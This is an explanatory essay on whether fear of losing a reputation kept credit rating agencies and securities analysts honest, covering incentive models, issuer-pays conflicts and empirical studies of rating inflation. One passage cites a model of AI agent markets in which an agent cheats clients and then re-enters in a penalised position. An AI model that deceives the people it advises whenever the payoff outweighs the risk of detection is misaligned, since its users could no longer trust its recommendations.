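# Did reputation keep credit rating agencies and securities analysts honest, and what follows for AI advisers?

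## What do rating agencies and securities analysts do, and who pays them?

Credit rating agencies and securities analysts advise investors. A credit rating agency publishes a letter grade that gives its opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. A securities analyst at a brokerage firm studies listed companies, forecasts their profits and recommends buying or selling their shares. Both repeatedly advise a large audience, and both depend for much of their income on parties who would like the advice to be favourable. The agencies usually respond to this concern by saying that an adviser's business depends on its reputation. If investors caught an adviser favouring the parties that pay it, they would stop listening, and those parties would then have no reason to pay. When this fear keeps advisers honest, it is called reputational discipline. Two episodes tested it severely: analysts'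 research around 2000 and the rating of mortgage securities before 2008. Whether reputation keeps advisers honest is now also a question about AI systems that many people consult for recommendations and that companies with commercial interests supply.

### What a rating is and who uses it

John Moody sold the first public bond ratings in 1909, in a manual on American railroad companies. (A bond is a loan that investors can trade.) Rivals followed, and by 2000, after decades of mergers, three large agencies remained: Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. The table gives simplified versions of their scales, from *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a staff report for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the 2008 crisis for the US government.

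| S&P and Fitch | Moody's | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | Aaa | Highest credit quality |
| AA | Aa | High credit quality |
| A | A | Strong capacity to pay |
| BBB | Baa | Adequate capacity to pay |
| BB | Ba | Possible credit risk |
| B | B | Significant credit risk |
| CCC | Caa | High credit risk |
| CC, C | Ca | Default likely or imminent |
| D | C | In default |

Agencies divide most of the grades further with pluses, minuses and numerals. The most important distinction is between "investment grade" bonds, rated BBB− or higher, and "speculative", or junk, bonds, which are rated lower.

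S&P Global Ratings' *Guide to Credit Rating Essentials* (2024) describes ratings as relative opinions, running from strongest to weakest, and not as exact measures of the chance of default. Companies with lower ratings have defaulted more often. S&P Global Ratings reports that 0.91 per cent of companies rated BBB defaulted within three years, against 4.17 per cent at BB, 12.41 per cent at B and 45.67 per cent at CCC or CC. Moody's bases its grades on expected loss, which is the probability of default multiplied by the share of the investment that a default would destroy. Its benchmark for Aaa is an expected loss over five years of less than 0.0016 per cent, or $16 on a $1 million bond. For Baa1, the top notch of Baa, it is less than 0.605 per cent, or $6,050.

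Most people whose savings depend on credit ratings never look at one. *Credit Rating Agencies* (Mandel, 2020), a paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, found that US households directly held less than 7 per cent of some $14 trillion in corporate bonds in 2019. Life insurers, mutual funds, pension funds and foreign investors held most of the rest. Fund managers use ratings to judge bonds, and their customers and regulators use the same ratings to judge the managers.

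Regulators also wrote ratings into their rules. In 1936 US bank regulators barred banks from buying speculative bonds, as defined by the rating agencies' manuals. According to White (2013), in *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies*, this gave private judgements the force of law. Later rules tied the capital a firm must keep against losses to the grades of the assets it held. Under a US rule of 2001, a bank needed five times as much capital for a BBB mortgage security as for one graded AAA or AA, and ten times as much for a BB one. For many such purposes only grades from officially recognised agencies counted, so investors bound by these rules needed those grades even if they did not believe them.

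### Why the borrower pays

Moody and his early rivals sold their manuals to investors. Around 1970 the agencies instead began to charge the issuer (the company, government or other body that sells the debt) and to give the grade to everyone else for free.

Nobody has fully explained why the agencies switched from charging subscribers to charging issuers. White suspects that photocopiers were the cause, because they let one subscriber supply many readers. Issuers had also become willing to pay for ratings, since banks and insurers could not easily buy bonds without them. The danger was plain at the time, because an issuer that disliked a rating could take its next bond to another agency. In 1968, when S&P started charging American towns and states for ratings, a *New York Times* reporter asked an S&P vice-president, Brenton Harries, whether the fees might create a conflict of interest. Harries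 said they would not. Economists have since used the switch to test whether he was right.

The agencies have a case for issuer-pays, since it makes grades free to small investors and gives analysts access to a company's managers and unpublished figures. Investors who pay for ratings also have an interest in the grades. Mandel points out that a bond fund gains from a harsh first grade, which lets it buy cheaply, and then from a slow downgrade, which keeps its portfolio looking sound. S&P also keeps its fee negotiators apart from its analysts, and a committee votes on each rating. But the conflict is worse under issuer-pays, because the party with most to gain from a particular grade also chooses who will give it. White found that by 2013 only one of the ten officially recognised US agencies, Egan-Jones, still relied on investors' fees alone.

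### How a pool of mortgages becomes AAA

When an agency rates a company's bond, it assesses the company as it is. In structured finance, bankers design the debt with the rating in mind. To create a mortgage-backed security (MBS), they place hundreds or thousands of mortgages in a separate legal entity, which sells bonds and pays the bondholders from the homeowners' payments. The bonds are divided into tranches with a fixed order of payment. The senior tranche receives money first, and the junior tranche takes the first losses.

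A toy example shows why this produces so many high grades. It comes from Marginal Revolution's *The Dark Magic of Structured Finance* (2010), a post on an economics blog, which took it from Robert Pozen's book *Too Big To Save*. Take 100 mortgages. Each pays $1 or, with a probability of 5 per cent, nothing, and each defaults or pays independently of the others. Now cut the pool into 100 tranches of $1. Tranche 1 pays only if no mortgage defaults, tranche 2 pays if at most one does, and tranche 10 pays if at most nine do. In general, tranche *k* fails when *k* or more mortgages default, so that

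P(tranche *k* fails) = Σ C(100, *j*) × 0.05^*j* × 0.95^(100 − *j*), summed from *j* = *k* to 100.

Tranche 1 has a 99.4 per cent chance of failing. Tranche 10 has a 2.82 per cent chance, which is lower than that of a single mortgage, and tranche 17 has a chance of about one in 100,000. If the example covers five years, tranche 17 and every tranche above it are safe enough to meet Moody's benchmark for Aaa. So 84 of the 100 tranches could carry the top grade, though no mortgage in the pool comes close to meeting that benchmark. An average of five mortgages still default, but the bottom tranches absorb almost all of the loss.

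Real deals had similar proportions. In the Commission's typical MBS, 80 per cent of the bonds are AAA, 15 per cent AA or A, and 3 per cent BBB. The remaining 2 per cent is BB bonds and an "equity" slice, which is usually unrated and takes the first losses. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, put the AAA share at 70 to 85 per cent across structured finance.

A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) can apply the same pooling and division to the weaker tranches. Suppose a banker collects tranche 10 from each of 100 separate pools, each with a 2.82 per cent chance of failing, far too high for Baa1. The banker pools these and divides them into new tranches. If their failures are also independent, tranche 10 of the CDO has only about a 0.05 per cent chance of failing, and the top 88 tranches meet the Aaa benchmark. The Commission's typical CDO, built from BBB tranches of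 MBS, was 76 per cent AAA.

These results depend on the mortgages defaulting independently. If all 100 always defaulted together or not at all, every tranche would have a 5 per cent chance of failing, and dividing the pool would make none of them safer. Actual mortgages are somewhere between these two cases, because a fall in house prices hurts many borrowers at once. Errors in the estimated default rate also grow at each step. If the rate is 6 per cent instead of 5, tranche 10 of the mortgage pool fails 7.75 per cent of the time, and the failure rate for tranche 10 of the CDO rises from 0.05 per cent to nearly 25 per cent. Coval, Jurek and Stafford, the finance economists on whose work Pozen's example is based, concluded that most of these securities could have earned high ratings only if the agencies were extraordinarily confident of their estimates of default and correlation.

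Investors still bought these securities in enormous quantities. A buyer whose rules forbade B-rated loans could own an AAA slice of a pool of such loans, and Benmelech and Dlugosz note that CDO slices paid more interest than corporate bonds with similar ratings. The number of new structured tranches in Moody's records rose from 9,353 in 2000 to 47,055 in 2006. Most buyers could not check the ratings and had only the letter grade and the agency's name to go on. Jerome Fons, a former managing director at Moody's, acknowledged that investors generally could not get data on the individual loans and that many could not understand the methods of analysis.

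### Analysts at brokerage firms

A sell-side analyst works for a brokerage or investment bank, which sells securities and trading services, and usually follows a group of companies in one industry. In reports, the analyst forecasts a company's earnings and recommends whether to buy, hold or sell its shares. Brokerages and investment banks also employ bond analysts, whose work, White observes, overlaps with that of the rating agencies.

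An analyst's profit forecast is easy to check. If the analyst predicts a profit of $1.10 a share for the quarter and the company reports $1.02, every client can see within months that the forecast was eight cents too high. Recommendations are harder to judge, because the result depends on the period and the benchmark, and a plain "buy" specifies neither. A share recommended at $50 might stand at $54 a year later. If the market as a whole rose by 15 per cent over that year, the client would have done better in an index fund. If the share reached $70 during the year, a client who sold then did very well.

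Analysts are paid less directly than rating agencies. Around 2000, fund managers seldom got a separate bill for research. They sent share trades through brokers whose research seemed useful, and the commission on those trades covered both the trading and the research. Analysts therefore had a reason to be right, since a fund manager could send the next order to another broker. They also had a reason to encourage trading, and a "buy" recommendation can bring orders from any client with cash, while a "sell" mainly interests clients who already own the share.

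The other source of money was investment banking. The analyst's employer also arranged share sales and advised on mergers, for fees from the companies the analyst covered. These fees became more important after US regulators abolished fixed commissions in 1975 and commission rates fell. An affiliated analyst is one whose employer does this kind of business with the company the analyst covers. The company does not buy the report, but it can choose its bank, and it is unlikely to choose one whose analyst has just told investors to sell its shares.

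### The firms' own defence

In 2002, the agencies were under attack for having rated the energy company Enron as investment grade until days before its bankruptcy. Standard & Poor's (S&P) told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that year that investors accepted its ratings because of its "excellent track record and its reputation". Its president, Leo O'Neill, defended the large agencies at a 2002 hearing and, according to Dawn, described the ratings as "subject to intense market scrutiny every day". On its website, S&P now defends the issuer-pays model in much the same way, saying that free publication leaves its ratings "scrutinized every day by all corners of the market, the media, and academia". Mandel's paper contains the same words and adds a point the agencies usually leave implicit, that they have a strong incentive not to cut corners during a credit boom because they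 know that every boom ends and that investigators will then go through their decisions.

*The Economist* argued in 1996 that "market forces should make rating agencies careful of their good names" (quoted in Mariano, 2008, *Do Reputational Concerns Lead to Reliable Ratings?*). If investors lose faith in an agency, they will ignore its ratings. Those ratings will then not lower issuers' borrowing costs, so issuers will not pay for them. This reasoning is sound if investors are free to ignore a rating, but rules prevented many of them from doing so.

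The courts did little to make up for any weakness in that chain, so the rating agencies' honesty depended mostly on reputation. Before 2010 a securities rule shielded the agencies from liability for misstatements in public offering documents, and judges accepted that ratings were merely opinions. One ruled in 1999 that an investor's reliance on ratings was "not reasonable".

Rating agencies and securities analysts also worked in conditions where reputation had a good chance of keeping them honest. Moody's has rated bonds for more than a century, so it has had future business to protect. Agencies and brokerage firms put their names and dates on their opinions, and most ratings are public, although S&P Global Ratings' *Public, Subscription, Private and Confidential Credit Ratings* lists other kinds that the general public can't examine. Borrowers eventually repay or default, and companies eventually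 announce their profits, so their opinions can be checked. Because of these conditions, and because a paying party wants a particular answer, the two trades come close to a fair test of whether reputation keeps advisers honest. An adviser whose opinions are private, or whose mistakes are never discovered, would have less reason to fear for its reputation.

Ratings take longer to check against outcomes than earnings forecasts do, and the results are easier to dispute. A single default does not show that a BBB grade was wrong; testing the grade takes a large group of bonds and several years. Even then, the result depends on what the grade meant. Mandel looked at mortgage securities and CDOs that Moody's and S&P had rated in 2006. By 2016, 22 per cent of the mortgage securities in the top class had defaulted, against 82 per cent of those below investment grade; for CDOs the figures were 19 and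 44 per cent. Mandel counts this in the agencies' favour because the higher grades defaulted less often, but an investor who had taken Aaa to mean an expected loss of $16 in a million would disagree.

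## How can fear of losing a reputation keep an adviser honest, and when does it fail?

Because ratings take a long time to check, an adviser can collect a fee for a misleading opinion today and lose business over it only years later, if at all. Economists reason that fear of losing a reputation keeps the adviser honest only if the expected loss is larger than the fee. They use this comparison in models of rating agencies to explain why an agency that cares about its reputation might still inflate its ratings.

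### The basic condition

Suppose an adviser makes a profit of π each year from honest work. This year a client offers an extra fee, *f*, for a better report than the evidence supports. If the adviser accepts, its customers discover the misreport with probability *q*, and they then leave for good. The adviser would lose π next year and in every year after that. A dollar next year is worth only a fraction δ of a dollar now, so the reputation cost, which is the present value of the lost profit, is

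δπ + δ²π + δ³π + … = δπ/(1 − δ).

Honesty pays when the extra fee is no larger than this cost multiplied by the chance of bearing it:

*f* ≤ *q*δπ/(1 − δ).

Suppose π = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, with money in millions of dollars. The reputation cost is then 0.45/0.1, or $4.5 million. An adviser will turn down an extra $1 million if it thinks the chance of discovery is at least 0.22. It will turn down $3 million only if it thinks the chance is at least 0.67. It would take any amount above $4.5 million even if it were certain that customers would find out.

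An adviser that plans to misreport every year faces the same condition. It would earn π + *f* a year until discovery, which has a present value of (π + *f*)/(1 − δ(1 − *q*)). This exceeds π/(1 − δ), the value of permanent honesty, exactly when *f* is greater than *q*δπ/(1 − δ).

An adviser that loses its reputation loses future profit, so a firm that only just covers its costs has no reason to protect its name. Klein and Leffler argued in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) that any seller keeps up its quality only if customers pay enough above cost to make their future business worth more than the gain from cheating once. Lo (2012), in *Reputation and Competition among Information Intermediaries*, notes that in models of this kind reputation also keeps new firms out, so the market has room for a handful of firms at most. The high profits and small number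 of competitors that critics of the rating agencies often complain about therefore also give an agency a reason to protect its reputation.

### Five things that have to hold

An adviser stands to lose a lot from misreporting only if customers detect it, attribute it to dishonesty and take their business elsewhere. The adviser must also expect valuable future business and be unable to escape its past by taking a new identity.

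Detection has to be quick as well as likely. In the example, customers leave within a year. If they took five years longer, discounting would cut the reputation cost from $4.5 million to $2.7 million, and an adviser sure to be caught would still have reason to take $3 million. The adviser could also keep collecting extra fees until customers left.

It is hard to tell whether bad advice was dishonest, because honest advisers make mistakes too. Benabou and Laroque model this problem in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (1992) with insiders who have good but imperfect information about a share. When a misleading tip turns out wrong, investors cannot be sure that it was a lie, so the insider loses credibility only gradually and can mislead them again.

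Fear of losing a reputation keeps an adviser honest only if customers stop using an adviser they know has lied. A bank can't easily do that if its regulator requires rated bonds. Jeon and Lovo (2013), in *Credit Rating Industry*, a survey of the research, describe the law professor Frank Partnoy's view that what agencies really sell to issuers is a "regulatory license". If he is right, an agency caught lying would lose only the part of π in the basic condition that depends on customers believing its ratings.

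Future business is worth less to an adviser that expects its market to shrink. It may also be worth less to the manager making the decision than to the firm, since a manager who plans to leave next year will not bear most of the loss from a damaged reputation.

Fear of losing a reputation restrains an adviser less if it can start again under a new name, because it then loses only the difference between its old position and a newcomer's. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), a model of markets for AI agents, lets its agent cheat and then re-enter in a penalised position. Erasing past records has a similar effect. In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2023) modelled a long-lived firm that may be able to erase its records easily. He found that even a small share of firms willing to do this can eliminate the benefit of building a good reputation, because a clean record is then weak evidence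 of good conduct.

Reputation can fail to deter misreporting when several conditions are each moderately weak. Suppose an adviser's business is worth $4.5 million. If customers detect 80 per cent of misreports and recognise half of those as dishonest, and half of the business then leaves, the expected loss from misreporting is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × $4.5 million, or $0.9 million. The adviser would therefore gain by misreporting for an extra fee of $1 million.

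### One agency and two kinds of investor

The basic condition takes the extra fee as given. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, worked out how large a fee an agency can get for an inflated rating. In the simplest version of their model, there is one agency and one investment, which is equally likely to be good or bad. A good investment never defaults, and a bad one defaults with probability *p*. Events happen in this order:

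1. The agency announces its fee.
2. It receives a private signal of whether the investment is good or bad, and proposes a rating.
3. The issuer sees the proposed rating, decides whether to buy and publish it, and sets a price for the investment.
4. Investors see the price and any published rating, and decide how much to buy.
5. The investment pays or defaults.

Some investors are trusting and take a rating at face value. The others are sophisticated and allow for the agency's incentives, though they can't see its signal either. Trusting investors aren't necessarily foolish. Bolton and colleagues give the example of a pension fund manager who has little reason to do expensive research, especially on a complicated security, because the manager's pay hardly depends on how the fund's investments turn out. Rules that require good ratings weaken the incentive further.

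An issuer will not pay to publish a bad rating, which would only lower the price, so the agency earns its fee only by proposing a good one. When the agency receives a bad signal, the signal is correct with probability *e*, and a bad investment defaults with probability *p*, so the chance that the investment is bad and defaults is *ep*. If it defaults, investors in the model can tell whether the agency lied and, if it did, they ignore its ratings from then on. The expected cost of lying is therefore *ep*ρ, where ρ is the reputation cost. The agency inflates the rating if its fee is higher than this and reports truthfully if the fee is lower.

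The most it can charge for an inflated rating depends on the trusting investors. Let α be their share of the market and *G* the price per unit at which an investor who believes a good rating will buy two units. The issuer can then collect 2α*G* from them. Without a rating, it could sell one unit to every investor at a lower level of demand and collect an amount *N*. The issuer will pay no more than the difference, so the agency chooses to inflate when

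2α*G* − *N* > *ep*ρ.

Sophisticated investors know that such an agency would call every investment good, so they learn nothing from its rating. Lying is still worthwhile for the agency if there are enough trusting investors. If there are fewer, or if the reputation cost is higher, the agency does better by telling the truth. It then has to keep its fee at or below *ep*ρ, because sophisticated investors would know that a higher fee made lying worthwhile.

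The product *ep* takes the place of *q* in the basic condition, and it can be very small. Suppose the signal is right 90 per cent of the time and the reputation cost is again $4.5 million. If bad investments default 30 per cent of the time, a lie has an expected cost of about $1.2 million, which outweighs a $1 million fee. At a default rate of 20 per cent, the expected cost is only $810,000, and the agency lies. At 2 per cent, it is $81,000. An agency has least to fear when it exaggerates the safety of a security that will probably pay anyway. One such lie does little damage on average, but the damage can be great if an agency rates thousands of these securities and they all fail together. The size of *ep* is also one reason the model predicts more ratings inflation in booms.

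Better analysis can make the agency more or less honest, depending on which of two effects is stronger. If the agency's signal about an investment becomes more accurate, trusting investors will pay more for a good rating, so the agency can earn a higher fee by lying. But a bad signal also becomes more likely to mean a bad investment, so a lie is more likely to be exposed.

Bolton and colleagues also apply the model to tranching. In the model, sophisticated investors gain nothing when an issuer restructures an investment, because they already price its risk correctly on average, so the only purpose of restructuring is to get a better rating to show to trusting investors. This conclusion holds if no investor has a particular need for safe debt. In the mortgage example of 100 independent loans, however, the senior tranches were safer than the loans, and an investor who needed safety could have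 gained from buying one.

Bolton and colleagues' model assumes that investors can identify every lie that ends in default, which they call a somewhat extreme assumption. This makes reputation a stronger deterrent in the model, because an agency that could blame its rating method or the economy would have less to fear. The main version also takes the penalty for losing a reputation as an input instead of deriving it, so it cannot show how an agency acquires a good reputation or what it does with one.

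### Why an agency spends its good name

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, tested the agencies' claim that lax ratings would be too dangerous for them, using a model in which an agency's reputation can rise and fall. They concluded that the claim holds only if the agency earns a large enough fraction of its income from sources other than rating complex products. If complex products are a major source of income, there is always some chance that the agency is lax, and it is certain to inflate ratings once its reputation is good enough.

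Lo restates their model with only rational investors, so the result does not depend on investors being naive. An agency is either honest and always reports the truth, or opportunistic and reports whatever pays best. Investors do not know which type they face, and the agency's reputation is the probability they assign to its being honest. In each period a firm brings a new project, and the agency can see whether it is good. Investors finance only projects with a good rating, and the agency gets a fee only for those. Afterwards investors learn the quality of the project. A single good rating for a bad project therefore proves that the agency is opportunistic, and its ratings become worthless because everyone knows it would call any project good.

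Let μ be the share of projects that are good and *w* the fee for a good rating that investors fully believe. An agency that always tells the truth earns μ*w* in an average period, so its future business is worth δμ*w*/(1 − δ). A lie brings in *w* at once and destroys that future. The agency never lies if *w* is at most δμ*w*/(1 − δ), which means

δμ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1.

This is the basic condition when a lie is certain to be discovered. The size of the fee doesn't affect it, because a higher fee raises the reward for lying and the value of future business in the same proportion. The condition depends instead on how patient the agency is and how often an honest agency gets paid.

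Suppose δ is 0.6, as it might be for managers who doubt that the market will last, and only 30 per cent of projects are good. The left-hand side is then 0.45, so the future income from honest ratings is worth less than half of what the agency can get by lying now. Other income could keep the agency honest if a scandal would destroy that income too. The agency would need to earn at least 0.37*w* a period from other work, in addition to the 0.3*w* it expects from honest ratings of these projects, so 55 per cent of its honest income would have to come from elsewhere.

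Hunt (2009), in *Credit Rating Agencies and the "Worldwide Credit Crisis"*, questions whether a scandal would spread in this way. He argues that an agency has no reputation to lose in a product it has never rated, and that failure there may do little harm to its name in older products. Investors can reasonably think that a firm which misjudged mortgage CDOs still understands railway bonds. Even if the harm spreads, he adds, enough new business will outweigh it. Investors may also be right to rely on ratings of new products if those ratings have been good on average, even though some are bad. If Hunt is right, a long record in corporate bonds gave investors much less protection in structured finance than it seemed to.

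Even without enough other income, an opportunistic agency does not lie all the time. In an example with the same numbers, the fee rises in a straight line from 0, when a good rating tells investors nothing, to 1, when they believe it completely. Investors start out thinking the agency is as likely to be honest as not. If they expected an opportunistic agency to pass every bad project, they would believe that only 46 per cent of projects with good ratings were good, and the fee would be 0.23. A bad rating would convince them that the agency was honest, since only an honest one would give it. A perfect reputation from the next period on is worth 0.73 today, even to an agency that intends to lie about the next bad project it sees, so the agency does better to turn down this bad project than to pass it for 0.23.

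But the agency cannot always reject bad projects either, because investors would then fully believe its good ratings, and a lie would earn the full fee of 1, which is more than 0.73. In equilibrium it passes some bad projects and rejects others, and each rejection improves its reputation. Once investors think it at least 90 per cent likely to be honest, a good rating earns at least 0.73 even if they expect an opportunist to lie. The agency then has nothing more to gain by waiting, so it is certain to pass the next bad project.

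A good record therefore makes it more likely that the agency is honest, but it also increases what a dishonest agency can gain from a lie. Sobel had described similar behaviour in *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), where an adviser who is secretly an enemy gives accurate advice until the stakes are high enough to make deception worthwhile.

Bolton and colleagues describe the pattern in Mathis's model as a possible cycle, in which an agency builds its reputation with accurate ratings and later exploits it by selling inflated ones. The cycle can repeat only if investors give the agency another chance. In Lo's version they never do, so its reputation can collapse only once. If investors came to believe that new managers had reformed the agency, it would start again with a modest reputation and a reason to reject bad projects, until its reputation was strong enough to exploit again.

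Mathis and colleagues offer some evidence for their prediction. Other things being equal, the share of subprime mortgage securities that the three large agencies rated AAA rose over the eight years studied. The trend alone can't show whether the agencies were sacrificing their reputations by inflating ratings or had honestly become too optimistic about house prices, since we would expect it in either case.

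The same reasoning applies to advisers who are paid by commission, as many brokerage analysts partly are. Lo shows that the fee in the model can represent the share of buyers who follow a recommendation. A bad review then earns no commission because it produces no sales, so the adviser has the same reason to praise a poor product.

### When the wrong reputation pays

An adviser may care more about appearing accurate than about appearing honest, and the two can conflict. Jeon and Lovo describe a model by Mariano in which a rating agency wants investors to think its information is good but is unsure whether it is. Such an agency tends to give the rating most likely to match the outcome. Suppose everyone puts a bond's chance of default at 1 per cent, and the agency finds weak evidence that it is really 5 per cent. If the agency calls the bond safe, it will still look right 95 times in 100, so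 concern for its reputation gives it a reason to withhold a useful warning.

In Jeon and Lovo's model, a patient, established agency can commit to truthful ratings, and investors eventually learn how good its information is. But a new agency that must reach a certain reputation within a limited time to survive cannot credibly make that commitment. Its ratings end up only weakly related to what it knows, so investors cannot learn how good its information is.

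An agency also has a reputation with issuers. Sangiorgi and Spatt (2017), in *The Economics of Credit Rating Agencies*, point out that an agency may want investors to think it is tough and issuers to think it is lenient. Issuers can spot a lenient agency at once, because they often know the quality of their own debt and they see the proposed rating before deciding whether to publish it. Investors may have to wait years for defaults to show that an agency was lenient.

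Cole and Cooley (2014) call much of the regulators' concern about issuers paying for ratings a distraction. In their theory, reputation keeps ratings sound even when issuers pay, because issuers have no reason to buy ratings that investors do not believe. They see regulators' reliance on ratings as the more likely source of problems. If they are right, ratings should be reliable wherever investors are free to ignore them, no matter who pays.

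## Did reputation work for ordinary corporate bonds?

Reputation should work relatively well for corporate bonds, because companies publish accounts and anyone can compare two agencies' grades for the same bond. If issuers' fees distort ratings even for these bonds, reputation is a weaker restraint than the agencies have claimed. Economists have looked for distortion in the timing of downgrades and in the grades agencies give new bonds.

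### Do agencies delay bad news for valuable clients?

A downgrade makes borrowing more expensive, so an agency can help a client by delaying one. In *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation*, Covitz and Harrison (2004) looked for such delays by comparing about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and S&P with the prices of the companies' bonds.

Their method relies on the spread, the extra interest that investors demand for holding a risky bond instead of a safe one. When a company weakens, its spread rises. If most of the rise comes before the downgrade, investors knew about the trouble before the agency acted. Toscano (2017), in *Essays in Empirical Corporate Finance*, who later reused the method, measures this over about six months:

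anticipation = 100 × (spread one month before the downgrade − spread at the start) / (spread in the month of the downgrade − spread at the start).

Suppose the spread starts at 200 basis points and reaches 300 in the month of the downgrade. If it was already 280 a month earlier, anticipation is 80 per cent and the agency was late. If it was 220, anticipation is 20 per cent and the downgrade was mostly news to investors.

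An agency may be slow to downgrade every company, so the test compares how it treats different companies. Large issuers bring in the most fees, and companies about to fall from investment grade to junk have the most to lose from a downgrade. An agency that put its clients first would delay downgrades of both groups the most. An agency that put its reputation first would be especially prompt with them, because these delays would embarrass it most. Covitz and Harrison found no sign that conflicts of interest had an important influence on rating changes, and concluded that the agencies were motivated mainly by reputation.

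Some later research supports this view. *The information value of credit rating reports* found that the tone of S&P's written reports helps predict downgrades, which suggests that S&P is more concerned with building its reputation than with pleasing its clients. In a Smeal College of Business account of his work with Karl Muller and others, accounting professor Sam Bonsall also concludes that agencies act responsibly because they have a reputation to maintain.

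Covitz and Harrison's test can detect favouritism towards some clients, but not equal leniency towards all of them. It also covers only actual downgrades, so it misses companies that deserved a downgrade and never got one. And it works only if investors learn of the trouble from another source. If only the agency knew that a company was failing, and it said nothing, the spread would not rise before the downgrade and the agency would appear to have acted promptly.

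### When S&P began to charge companies

Economists can test Brenton Harries's claim that issuers' fees create no conflict of interest, because S&P didn't start charging companies until July 1974, four years after Moody's. During those four years, both agencies rated many of the same bonds, but only Moody's collected fees from the issuers.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P began charging issuers, Moody's gave the higher ratings. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose to match. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, enough to cut the interest on a bond by roughly 10 basis points, or $51,000 a year in 1974. According to the version published in 2012, S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality.

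The study compares S&P's rating with Moody's rating of the same bond, so a general improvement in companies' finances cannot explain the result. But the comparison does not show which agency was right before 1974, and S&P may have been too strict then. Issuers that pay for a rating may also tell the agency more, including some good news. This could explain higher ratings for weaker companies, whose prospects are harder to judge from outside, but it is a less convincing explanation for higher ratings where the fees were larger.

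### Comparing them with agencies that investors pay

Researchers have also looked for distortion by comparing the large agencies with agencies that charge investors. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) cites two such studies. Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013) found that issuer-paid ratings of particular bonds diverge from investor-paid ratings. Toscano lists their paper among several that found issuer-paid agencies slower to identify bad news and less accurate. Xia (2014) found that investor-paid ratings can discipline issuer-paid ones.

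Xia's result supports part of the reputation defence. When a rival has already warned investors, delay does more damage to a slow agency's reputation. But if issuer-paid ratings improve when such a rival appears, concern for reputation had not already made them as good as they could be.

Egan-Jones, the small agency that still relied on investors' fees in 2013, is the usual comparison. Karagodsky (2017), in *Essays in Corporate Finance*, found that its rating changes tended to come before S&P's, and before changes in share analysts' opinions as well. For companies that issued many bonds, Toscano found that S&P's ratings were about 1.8 notches higher than those of Egan-Jones in the years before a 2010 reform. (A notch is one step on the full scale, such as from A to A−.)

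That gap reflects Egan-Jones's own habits and incentives as well as S&P's inflation. Egan-Jones changes and reverses its ratings much more often than S&P, so some of its speed may come from a greater willingness to raise false alarms. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that it also tends to upgrade bonds that pay more interest. Such upgrades suit investors who want a high return but whose regulators require more capital against low-rated bonds.

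### Moody's becomes a listed company

In October 2000 the business-information company Dun & Bradstreet spun off Moody's as a company with its own shares. Moody's senior managers received shares and options, which gave them a personal stake in its profits. Former employees later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that Moody's began to put revenue first after the spin-off, but its chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, said he saw no particular difference in culture.

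Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2012), in *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?*, tested the employees' account on 8,505 new bonds from 901 companies, all rated by both Moody's and S&P. S&P remained a division of the publisher McGraw-Hill throughout. On average, Moody's ratings were 0.30 of a notch lower than S&P's from 1995 to 1999 and 0.29 of a notch higher from 2001 to 2005. This shift of nearly 0.6 of a notch came mostly from Moody's, since S&P's own standards did not change significantly. Moody's rated large issuers relatively harshly before 2000 and relatively favourably afterwards.

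The growth of Fitch, which other economists blame for lower standards, should have affected both agencies about equally. Kedia and colleagues also found an easing at Moody's when they used Fitch as the benchmark and when they compared only 1999 with 2001. But comparing two agencies cannot show that Moody's new ratings were too high in absolute terms, because its earlier ratings may have been too low.

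Issuers paid Moody's before and after 2000, so the fees alone can't explain the change. By the late 1990s, issuers had been paying Moody's for almost thirty years, and it was still the stricter of the two agencies. This suggests that reputation can restrain an issuer-paid agency, but that the restraint depends on who runs the agency and how they are rewarded.

The new owners may also have influenced Moody's ratings in another way. In *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (2015), Kedia and colleagues found that Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P to important companies in which Moody's two large, stable shareholders, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, had invested. The ratings were more favourable when the investment was larger and had lasted longer.

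### When a downgrade has a price

Herpfer and Maturana found a more direct way to measure what a downgrade costs a client. Some loan contracts tie a company's interest rate to its credit rating. In 2005, for example, Disney arranged to borrow up to $2.25 billion at 13 basis points above a benchmark rate if S&P rated it A+ or A, and at 14 if S&P rated it A−. Under this contract, a downgrade from A+ to A would cost Disney nothing, but a further cut to A− would cost it up to $225,000 a year. The median cost of a downgrade in the sample was $520,000 a year.

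Agencies were less likely to downgrade a company when a downgrade would cost the company more. A one-standard-deviation increase in that cost reduced the chance of a downgrade by 0.67 percentage points a quarter, or 26 per cent of the average rate. When agencies did downgrade, they were slower to do so if the cost was high. The effect was strongest where the agency's own rating determined the interest rate and the client was potentially more profitable for the agency. It was largely stable from 2001 to 2016.

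Herpfer and Maturana found the same reluctance to downgrade companies hurt by a sharp fall in commodity prices, which nobody could hide. This suggests that the reluctance did not arise only because companies facing an expensive downgrade hid bad news from the agencies. Herpfer and Maturana also compared the same loan at different times, as the cost of the next downgrade changed, which makes it harder to argue that the result reflects differences between the companies that chose these contracts and those that did not.

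These results are hard to reconcile with Covitz and Harrison's conclusion. Herpfer and Maturana's test is better evidence of whether agencies protect clients from costs, because it measures the cost directly and includes quarters without a downgrade. Covitz and Harrison may still be right that agencies avoid conspicuous delays when a large company's rating is falling towards junk.

### Why corporate ratings are easier to check

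In the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper *Believe Only What You See*, Elamin (2012) argues that rating agencies did a decent job with corporate bonds and failed with structured finance because outsiders could verify only the corporate ratings. A company's bonds are generally backed by all its assets and projects, and analysts can study its accounts and judge for themselves whether it will default. Buyers of structured products usually lacked the loan data to do the same, and the products had no long track record.

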